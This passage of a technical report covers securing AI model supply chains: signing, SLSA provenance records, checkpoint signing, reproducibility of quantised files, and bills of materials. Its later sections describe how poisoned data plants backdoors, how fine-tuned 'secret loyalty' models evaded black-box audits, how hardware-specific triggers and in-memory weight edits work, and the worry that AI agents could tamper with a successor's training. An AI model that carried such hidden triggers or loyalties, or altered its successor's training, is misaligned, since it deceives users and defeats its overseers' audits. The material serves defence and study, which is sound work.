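Faster hashing does not reduce the time needed to read data from storage or send it to a GPU. Spoczynski and Melara put the speed of a current connection between the main computer and a GPU at 32 gigabytes a second. At that speed, sending 1.4 terabytes through one connection would take 44 seconds, even if the hashing took no time. If the storage supplied only 2 gigabytes a second, the server would wait 700 seconds for the data.

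They also aim to close the gap between checking a model on the main processor and running it on the GPU. They plan to do this with Intel hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which code it is running. This protection had not yet been extended to GPUs when they wrote. Their sample code for loading a model reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone who replaced the file between the two reads would evade the check.

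### Where to sign and who signs

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as they create it, and at the latest when they store it in a registry or hub. If they sign only at publication, an insider could alter the model after training and the signature would cover the altered files. A second signature at publication is still useful because it shows who released the model. Users should check the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. CoSAI also wants hubs to check uploads and reject those with invalid signatures or unlisted files.

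At the firm, the training job should sign version 42's manifest before it uploads the files. The pipeline can check that signature before the tests run, and the signing service adds its own signature when the firm approves the release. The servers check for the signing service's signature because the training job also signs versions that later fail their tests.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NGC was the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA uses OMS with a certificate, and the catalogue marks the models as signed. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects users against changes in the catalogue or during download, but not against earlier tampering inside the company.

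NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A company that uses these models should therefore get the certificate once, verify it through a separate channel and keep its own copy.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic prototype at Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. People upload models as usual, and the hub signs them in the background under the uploader's identity. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result. Access controls determine who can sign on behalf of an organisation. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, so it is weaker evidence of adoption than NVIDIA's catalogue.

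Signing at upload is easy for publishers, but it shows only which account uploaded the model. Anyone who stole the account could upload a malicious model and receive a valid signature for it. Checking the signature also doesn't detect changes made before the upload.

Fewer tools enforce signatures when a model starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes one that Red Hat distributes, which adds a signature check to the servers an administrator selects. The tool checks files already on the server but cannot require a particular digest, so it would not by itself stop an old version with a valid signature from starting.

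### The argument over signing public models

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers already exploit weaknesses in the supply of open models and that hubs should introduce signing now. Their examples include malware on Hugging Face, accounts that imitate well-known companies, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that researchers found in 2023. The harm a stolen token can do depends partly on how many models its owner can access, which for some maintainers is hundreds.

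They also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too quickly for a standard solution, and that any solution would add too much overhead. Their timings answer the objection about overhead fairly well, since hashing even the largest model took about half an hour. They answer the objection about changing tools by arguing that hubs can introduce signing without waiting for changes to the software that trains and runs models.

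The history of signing gives more support to the sceptics. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with keys they manage, but fewer than 2% of its models have such signatures. PyPI once accepted similar signatures for Python packages but dropped them because few publishers used them and users could not verify many of them. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore partly because it spares publishers from managing keys. Signing models automatically at upload would save publishers more work, but it would not make users check the signatures.

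They do not expect signing to prevent most attacks. They follow the example of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs introduced after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, but do not stop a company from issuing one. Similarly, a thief with a leaked token could upload a model and obtain a valid signature, but the real publisher could find the unexpected entry in the log. A company that had already downloaded the model would have no warning until the publisher noticed the entry.

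## Recording how a model was produced

The signature on version 42's manifest lets a server check who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show how the firm made them. The signature would be equally valid if the weights came from a run on another machine with different data, rather than from the logged training run that the approvers have in mind. A provenance record adds this information by listing the process, inputs and outputs of a run. The system that carried out the run signs the record.

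SLSA advises against inferring how a model was produced from who has permission to add it, because permissions are almost impossible to set up correctly and keep correct, and somebody nearly always ends up on an access list by mistake. So although the firm lets trainers add versions only through the training job, it should not assume that every version in the registry came from that job. If the pipeline requires a signed record from the training system, a person with accidental write access can still upload a file but cannot pass it off as the result of a training run.

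### The record for version 42

SLSA's provenance format is an in-toto statement, like the manifest inside an OMS signature. Suppose version 42 is a fine-tuned copy of an open model that the firm downloaded in the spring. Its record might look like this, with the field names that SLSA uses:

| Content | SLSA field | Entry for version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Output digests | subject | SHA-256 digest of each file in the artefact |
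| Training job identity | builder | The training platform and the service account that ran the job |
| Type of process | buildType | The firm's standard fine-tuning procedure |
| Choices made by the trainer | externalParameters | Code repository and branch, learning rate, number of steps, random seed |
| Choices made by the platform | internalParameters | Number and type of GPUs |
| Code | resolvedDependencies | Identifier of the exact commit (saved state of the code) |
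| Data | resolvedDependencies | Digest of each dataset's manifest |
| Starting checkpoint | resolvedDependencies | Digest of the open model's manifest |
| Framework | resolvedDependencies | Version and digest of the training software |

Before testing version 42, the pipeline checks that the training platform signed the record, that the recorded code commit is on the main branch and that every recorded dataset is on the approved list. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes making promotion depend on verifiable claims of this kind about training and release.

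The entry for training data is the hardest to design. Recording only a dataset's name takes little space, but the dataset's contents may change while the name stays the same. The firm could instead record a digest of every training example and later check whether a particular document was among them. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how much detail to record. A digest of the dataset's manifest is a reasonable compromise, since it identifies the exact contents without listing billions of examples in each record.

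SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, so the job may have read a dataset that the record omits.

### What the SLSA levels would require

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to forge their provenance. The current version of the specification is 1.2, whose last release candidate SLSA (2025) published in November 2025. It has four build levels, which SLSA's *Build* sets out for ordinary software. Applied to the firm's training job, they would mean roughly the following:

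| Level | What the training job needs | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A consistent procedure and an automatic record of who ran it, how, and from what main inputs | Mistakes, such as releasing a model trained from the wrong code |
| L2 | A hosted training platform that writes and signs the record itself | Changes to the model after training |
| L3 | A platform that isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the trainers' code | Tampering during training by insiders, other users or thieves with stolen credentials |

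Many teams could reach L1 quickly, because experiment-tracking software already logs most of this information. But an L1 record may be incomplete and unsigned, and anyone can forge it. At L2, forging the record takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy. According to SLSA, this level should deter people who would face consequences if caught, such as employees who could be fired.

L3 guards against the kind of credential theft that TanStack suffered. On an L3 platform, the trainers' code runs in a separate environment from the program that signs the record. L3 also forbids one run from influencing another, even within the same project. A training job that resumes from whatever checkpoint it finds in a shared folder would break this rule. To comply, it would have to name the checkpoint as an input and check its digest.

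A model's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its inputs. Version 42 could reach L3 even though nobody knows how the publisher trained the open model it started from. SLSA has this rule so that companies can make progress without waiting for every supplier, but a buyer who sees "L3" on a model may wrongly assume that it also covers the model's inputs.

### Why training fits poorly

A software build usually takes minutes and follows a script, so a developer can run it again if something looks wrong. A large training run can last for months, and repeating it to check a record would cost as much as the original run.

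Chaudhuri and colleagues list differences besides the improvised steps of many training runs. Many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run in progress, because restarting is expensive. A record written at the start would omit these additions. Human raters can also influence the weights by scoring the model's answers during training, so the record has to cover their work too.

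Isolation is difficult because training relies on specialised processors and may spread across many machines. The higher SLSA levels require that the person who starts the run not control the program that writes the record. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, this calls for reusable training programs that support such processors, something that build platforms for ordinary software rarely need.

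*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype in which users supply their materials and a fixed program trains the model, computes the digests and signs the record. Users cannot run their own training scripts, because code running inside the job could falsify the record. This restriction improves isolation but reduces flexibility, so the prototype might suit a firm that fine-tunes similar models every month, but hardly a research team that changes its training code daily.

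Software engineers can also check a build by repeating it elsewhere and comparing the results bit for bit. Training the same model twice, however, often gives slightly different weights, partly because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the training record is therefore the only authoritative account of a checkpoint's origin. If the firm loses version 42's record, it cannot recreate the evidence by training the model again.

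### Google's three ways of collecting provenance

In 2024, Google was adopting the SLSA format for its own models and for its open-source AI work. The signed records that tie each model to its service account would use this format. Google planned to check all its models against the signing keys it expected, and to add the training data to the records later. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the information:

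- **Explicit logging.** The libraries that read datasets and save checkpoints record each use. The entries are easy to interpret, but a program that reads a file by another route leaves no entry.
- **Harvesting infrastructure logs.** Storage systems already log every file access, so coverage is nearly complete. The difficulty lies in working out which of millions of low-level entries belong to which model.
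- **An execution sandbox.** The job declares its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox blocks access to anything else. This gives the most reliable record, but only if the company requires every team to work inside it.

Google was exploring the second method because it already had comprehensive access logs. A smaller firm would probably do better to start with explicit logging in the one training job that feeds its registry. It could then compare the resulting record with the file store's log. A dataset that appears only in the file store's log would suggest that the record is incomplete.

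Since then, signing has progressed more clearly than provenance. The signing program released in 2025 lets a training job sign with a certificate tied to the job's identity, much as Google had planned for its internal models. When Sigstore announced the program, it still described trusted provenance for machine learning as "a future step". Google also listed tamper-proof records among its goals but did not report how far the internal roll-out had come.

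*SLSA for Models*, a public proof of concept, generates SLSA records for models. Its example trains a model on CIFAR10, a set of small images, and the project leaves for future work any training that uses GPUs or takes several hours. SLSA has added a track for source code, as Google had proposed, but a track for dependencies appears only in a working draft, according to SLSA's *What's new*.

Speakers at an OpenSSF (2026) conference in October said that AI models still fall outside established provenance frameworks. They named four gaps: fragmented histories, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline logs that someone could alter unnoticed. They also reported closing these gaps in a working pipeline by combining existing tools, so the obstacle may now be integrating tools more than inventing new ones.

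### Signing every checkpoint

An attacker who can write to the checkpoint folder could replace the latest checkpoint, then wait for training to be interrupted or interrupt it themselves. The job would resume from the attacker's weights, and the final signature would cover the result. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore prefer to sign every checkpoint of long runs in shared environments, but they left this off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them can delay training.

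The size comes partly from data that the finished model does not need. For a model with 70 billion weights, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the weights and two running values that the training method keeps for each of them, all at four bytes:

70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 840 gigabytes

One program hashing 2 gigabytes a second would need seven minutes to hash the whole checkpoint. If training stopped for that long every hour, the firm would lose about 12% of its computing time. But each machine can save and hash its own part of the checkpoint, so 60 machines would need about seven seconds. They can also do this while training continues.

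*Verde* (2025) supports the view that the overhead is manageable. It proposes a way to settle disputes between two parties that ran the same training program and got different results. A referee compares the digests of their checkpoints and finds the first pair that differ. Both parties then rerun only the stretch leading up to that pair, with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until a single step remains. According to *Verde*, hashing the model after every step would add a great deal of overhead, but hashing occasional checkpoints takes negligible time compared with the training itself.

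Comparing digests also catches accidental errors. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how models develop during training, using published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. It required every checkpoint in a series to have a different digest. A widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files with different checkpoint labels contained identical weights. The files loaded normally and had the right size, so simpler checks would have missed the fault.

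The firm should sign every checkpoint from which a run might resume, and the job should refuse to load any checkpoint without a valid signature. The signature should also cover the training method's running values, because changing them would affect what the model learns next. Signing doesn't help if an intruder controls the training job, because the job would then sign the altered checkpoint itself.

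### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the signature on the original model no longer matches. The firm's record for version 42 links it to the open model by listing that model's digest as the starting checkpoint. If the publisher also supplies a signed record, an investigator can trace version 42 back to the original training run.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save a small additional file called an adapter. The same adapter behaves differently on another base model, so signing the adapter alone is not enough, and the manifest has to cover both the adapter and the base model.

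Merging combines models without further training. In the simplest case, an engineer averages the weights of two models that have the same architecture:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

The merged model has a new digest, which cannot be used to identify its parents. Its record therefore needs the digests of both parents, the value of α and the version of the merging program. If the record omitted the second parent, the firm could later learn that this parent was poisoned and not realise that it had used it in the merge.

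A company that pays a supplier to fine-tune its model may want stronger evidence than the supplier's signed statement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that hashes intermediate states during fine-tuning so that an auditor can detect changes to the stored states. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes mathematical proofs of which data batches and updates the supplier used. It treats provenance records as a complement to these proofs, because the records can establish which datasets the supplier was allowed to use.

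### Quantised models that nobody can check

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, often made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature does not cover this copy, and a dishonest publisher could add a backdoor during quantisation and sign the result.

The alternative to trusting the publisher is to repeat the quantisation and compare digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could do this. They describe a quantised file Q as the output of a process T:

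Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W stands for the full-precision weights and θ for the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. C is the calibration data, a file of statistics about which weights matter most. M covers the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. E is the computing environment, including the version of the quantisation program and how it was compiled.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to reproduce it exactly.

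None of the 198 repositories passed. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, under a generous rule that accepted weights from the declared base model. No repository recorded the environment. Nineteen descriptions named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantisation program, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings.

The result of zero reflects record-keeping more than the files themselves, because GGUF has no field for the environment and so no file could have passed that part of the check. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They reproduced one using only the published descriptions. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

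One missing detail was the exact quantisation recipe. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard four-bit format, but the publisher had kept some parts of the models at higher precision. The file lists which parts, so a checker can copy the recipe. For one small model, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of 23 quantised versions from the labels alone, but all 23 with the recipes.

The other detail was rounding. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares, and the program searches for the scale that causes the least error. During the search it often computes a × b + c. Some compiled versions round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once. This tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers.

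With default settings, an Arm and an x86 computer produced different files for three of the four formats tested. With the single-rounding shortcut turned off, their files matched in all four formats. Turning it off raised perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750, a quality difference within the margin of error.

The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it runs on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file. They also failed to recreate the calibration data for one model, even with the same text and software release. None of the data's 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, and using the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. Publishers therefore have to supply the original calibration file.

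#### How much tampering can hide

If honestly produced copies of a model differ, a checker might accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. A checker who did not know the environment would have to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could alter nearly two million weights by one step each without the changes looking suspicious.

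A targeted change needed far fewer edits. Slightly adjusting the stored numbers for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the paper's three statistical tests detected the change. The attack worked on only two of three prompts, but it shows that such tests can't be relied on.

Checking a random sample of the file does not solve the problem either. If an attacker changed m of the file's N blocks and a checker recomputed k of them, the chance of finding a changed block would be at least

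1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker changed 100 of them, the checker would need to recompute about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding a changed one. With fewer changed blocks, the number to recompute rises until recomputing the whole file is simpler.

#### The proposed remedy

Liu and Tsai want llama.cpp to turn off the rounding shortcut by default. A developer had proposed this change in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September. Whoever quantises a model would then sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent parties would repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a log that nobody can edit, so ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves.

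SLSA's format can already record the calibration file and the environment, but does not require them. A draft by Sharif (2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, includes digests of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation program. Liu and Tsai object that the program's digest is enough to identify it, but not to build an equivalent on another computer.

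Debian, a free operating system, can now reproduce more than 96% of its software packages after a decade of work, which gives some grounds for optimism. The evidence for quantised models is still narrow. The trial covered mostly one publisher's files, and the experiments used models of at most 14 billion weights, quantised on ordinary processors. Methods that quantise on GPUs may not be reproducible at all.

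Even an exact match does not show that a model is safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them. Quantising them correctly then produces the harmful model, and everyone who repeats the process gets the same file.

Because the firm quantises its own models, it can check them more easily than a stranger on Hugging Face could. It can keep the calibration file, pin the software version and settings, and have a second machine under a different service account repeat the quantisation before release. The pipeline stops if the digests of the two outputs differ.

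### Bills of materials and finding affected models

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Companies use it to find products that contain a faulty component and to check licences. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), these versions extend the list to models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance.

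A bill of materials overlaps with the provenance record, but it describes in detail what a product contains, including versions and licences. SLSA provenance describes more coarsely how a platform made the product, but it provides stronger evidence because the platform signs the record during the build. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that AI needed a separate bill of materials, though they were open to changing their minds. They reasoned that provenance could hold the supply-chain information and a model's public description could hold the rest.

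An unsigned list typed by hand may be wrong. *AIBoMGen* has the training platform generate and sign the list. Another tool, kBs-aibom, marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can tell what a developer stated from what the tool inferred.

These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the firm learns in December that someone poisoned one of its datasets. It can search for affected models as follows:

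1. Put the digest of the poisoned dataset on a list.
2. Find every run that used an item on the list as an input.
3. Add the digests of those runs' outputs to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing new.

The first search might find version 39, which was trained directly on the poisoned dataset. The second could find a merged model that used version 39 as a parent, and the third a quantised copy of that model. Searching only for the dataset would miss the merged model and its copy, because neither was trained on it directly.

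The same search can find models trained with a faulty framework. *SLSA for Models* gives this as a reason to keep provenance, because a company can quickly see which models it may have to retrain. Maruseac (2025), an engineer at Google, described combining signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials in GUAC, an open-source program for searching such data. OpenSSF still listed the connection to GUAC as a future plan in its account of the Kaggle experiment.

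The search finds models that may be affected. Some may not be, because a model may have used the faulty framework without ever running the faulty part, and a few poisoned examples may have had no effect. Missing entries are more serious, because if an engineer fed extra data into a run without recording it, a search for that data will miss the model. The firm should therefore treat any model with an incomplete record as affected until tests or storage logs suggest otherwise.

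## Attacks that pass the release checks

The firm can search its records for affected models only once somebody knows that a dataset is poisoned. Until then, a version 42 trained on that dataset goes through the pipeline like any other version, and all its signatures are valid because nobody has changed the files since training. The signatures are also valid if the culprit was authorized to choose the data or edit the tests, or if an attacker alters the model in a server's memory without changing the files.

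### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a model by adding training examples that teach it unwanted behaviour. The attacker may not need an account at the firm. Developers collect much of the text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from public websites and code repositories where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public GitHub repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

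In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. These results contradict the assumption in earlier research that an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison.

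*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset, and that 100 documents were generally too few. It adds that the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and that the largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. The experiments therefore show that a large dataset does not dilute a simple backdoor, but not how many documents it would take to make a leading model leak customers' data on command.

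Spot checks are nearly useless at such low concentrations. If all documents were about the same length, a reviewer would have to read more than 600,000 of them to expect to find one of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters can check every document, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could get enough poison past a filter that catches 99.9% of it by publishing a thousand times as much. That larger amount would still be only 0.00029% of the training text for a hypothetical model with five trillion weights. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times the size of the largest one tested, which nobody has shown.

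A filter may be unable to detect some poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another kind of attack, the model being trained learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither.

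Outsiders who poison public data can't control whether their documents survive filtering or have the intended effect. An insider who can read the filter's code has a better chance, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check their private fine-tuning data less thoroughly than public text. If the firm fine-tunes on past conversations, that data isn't entirely private, because customers wrote one side of each conversation. A group of customers could also rate bad answers highly to influence later training.

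### Secret loyalties

A backdoor usually links one fixed trigger to one fixed response, whereas a model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, without its users or auditors knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML position paper, lists hostile states and executives at AI companies among the possible principals.

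In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger built the first test models of this kind for their paper *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5 in three sizes: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models learned to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the users already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

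The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the conditions were met and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user did not hold the required views or the act would have benefited a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals made the loyalty narrower and so harder to find by accident. Lamerton and Roger also penalised the models during training for departing from their original answers to ordinary questions.

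The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. In a model trained without the refusals, these rates were 22% and 19%, respectively.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their weights. They used five techniques with prompts written in advance, such as asking a model about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer. They also used Petri, a program that conducts its own conversations with a model.

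| What the auditor knew | Detection with prepared prompts | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little difference from the original models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little difference |
| Also the conditions that activate the loyalty | 0% | Little difference |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model | Little difference |
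| Both the politician and the conditions | 18% for the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits, but also in up to 70% for an original model |

Even the best-informed auditors struggled, because an ordinary model sometimes gives a loyal-looking answer to an extreme prompt. There were only 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge, and only 20 Petri audits for each combination of model and level. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the zeros across all the techniques are more convincing.

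An auditor could test suspected politicians one at a time and compare the results. But each combination of politician and conditions needs its own set of conversations, so the auditor has to start with a short list of suspects.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five out of seven, three out of five and one out of three were poisoned, respectively.

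A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, so Haiku gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. Even one correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but at the concentration Souly and colleagues used, a sample of this size would almost certainly have contained no poison. The firm's fine-tuning set is small enough for a model to read in full, and doing so before training would be a sensible check to add.

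### Why tests miss a trigger

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of customers' past questions, the chance that at least one of n test questions contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 questions, a test set of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including it. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker uses, the chance is zero, because no past customer has typed it. Even if the test set includes the trigger, one bad answer in 3,000 lowers the score by about 0.03 percentage points, so version 42 could still pass if nobody reads that answer.

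Asking more test questions helps catch a fault that occurs at random, but an attacker can make a backdoor's trigger as rare as necessary to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two signals at once, such as a certain kind of program code and a certain company's name. A developer testing the model internally might never combine them.

The trigger can also lie outside the text. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a backdoor, demonstrated by the security company CertiK, that makes an AI agent use its tools in harmful ways only on particular hardware. It exploits small differences in how processors round numbers, like those that produce different quantised files from the same model. A model could pass the final tests on the firm's test server and still misbehave on its production servers,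 so the firm should run those tests on the same processors and software that will serve customers.

Auditors with access to the weights may do better. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected backdoors, but it is unclear whether this works on models trained to defeat such measurements. They did not try these measurements on their own models.

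Since no test can rule out a hidden trigger, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a model can do after release. If the firm's model can only propose refunds, and ordinary software rejects any above $50, a backdoor cannot empty the firm's account in one conversation. The firm can also log the model's answers and check them for signs of a trigger.

### People and AI agents with authority

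Trainers at the firm are allowed to choose training data, so one of them could add a few hundred conversations containing a trigger to an approved dataset without exceeding their permissions. This might be enough to create a backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor for comparison, it worked every time after 896 examples. The provenance record would correctly identify the altered dataset, and the pipeline would release the model.

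An evaluator could remove the question most likely to expose the fault, and an engineer could weaken the data filter they maintain. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filter regularly with known harmful examples. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have tampered with it.

Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives as a risk. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They worry most about a period of sudden progress in AI, when control over a very capable model could bring great power. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as examples of leaders who escaped oversight for years. These cases make the concern plausible, but none involved an AI model.

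*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour is closer to the danger Banerjee and Aarne describe, but people discovered it, and it does not prove that anyone planted it.

AI agents that write training code or prepare data have similar opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne fear that an agent with unintended goals could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They judged that models at the time probably lacked the necessary abilities but might soon acquire them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that agents are skilled at gaining access, but it is not evidence that they want to alter a successor.

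An agent may not need to break any rule to influence a new model, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to that trait. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this happens only if both models come from the same original model, which is common when a company uses one version to help train the next. The firm should therefore record which model wrote each artificial training example.

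#### What approval by several people can do

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise changes to datasets and filters. At the firm, a second person would have to read the conversations that a trainer wanted to add. This would stop a malicious trainer acting alone, or a thief with one stolen account, if the second person could recognise poisoned conversations. A person can read a few hundred conversations in a day but not 60,000, so the firm should ask for additions in small batches and have a model screen the large ones.

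Adding approvers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. Ten people who see only that version 42 scored 94% know no more about a hidden trigger than two people do. Approvers are more useful if each has a different task, such as reading the data, checking the training code or trying to make the model misbehave.

Approvers can also collude or give in to pressure. If a chief executive appoints both approvers and can dismiss them, their two signatures may reflect only the executive's decision. The firm could report every override and the reason for it to its board and an outside auditor, and store the override log where executives cannot delete it. An executive could still misuse an override, but the board or auditor would probably question it.

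The rule also needs adapting for AI agents. Two agents running on the same model may share a flaw or a hidden loyalty, so the firm should not count them as two approvers. Agents can propose changes to data and code, but people should approve those changes.

Separating teams so that few people understand the whole data filter makes the filter harder for an insider to evade. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this separation slows work down, may make the filter worse, and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

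### Changes in a server's memory

Once a server has checked and loaded version 42, it may run for weeks from the copy in its memory before it reads the files again. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the security company Eclypsium, describes work with NVIDIA to show how an attacker could alter a model at this stage without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium's full report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the difference between the checked files and the running model an "integrity gap". An attacker could change the weights, an adapter, the system prompt or the model's temporary working data.

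*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, Eclypsium changed the weights remotely so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

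The attacker first needs extensive control of the server. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Other targets include the firmware, the built-in software that runs a machine's components. A change in memory disappears when the server reloads the model, but malicious firmware could repeat the change after each reload.

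NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this path. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed Eclypsium's findings, which Eclypsium says also apply to other manufacturers' hardware. Both sides can be right, because the protections work only on servers where someone has turned them on. Eclypsium sells products for this problem, and its demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would succeed against a well-configured server.

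Other research supports the concern about firmware. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a baseboard management controller firmware package that many data-centre servers use. The controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely.

Attackers can also exploit the memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* reports that a University of Toronto team did this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and changed eight bits. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* says that such changes could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The firm would soon notice a model that was almost always wrong, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to secret control.

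Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two later attacks changed bits in the graphics card's memory to gain full control of the host computer's memory as well. Both worked only when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. It is off by default, so the firm's administrators have to turn it on.

An attacker may be able to alter a running model without compromising any hardware. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a demonstration by their company, Stealthium, in which a malicious software library edited a small model in GPU memory with ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT. The files on disk did not change. Stealthium sells a tool to detect such edits, and a demonstration on a small model is weak evidence about large production systems. It is mainly a reason for independent researchers to test whether a library could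 do the same to a large model spread over many GPUs, and whether anyone would notice. In the meantime, the firm has a good reason to check the digests of its serving software as well as those of the model.

### What hardware attestation can add

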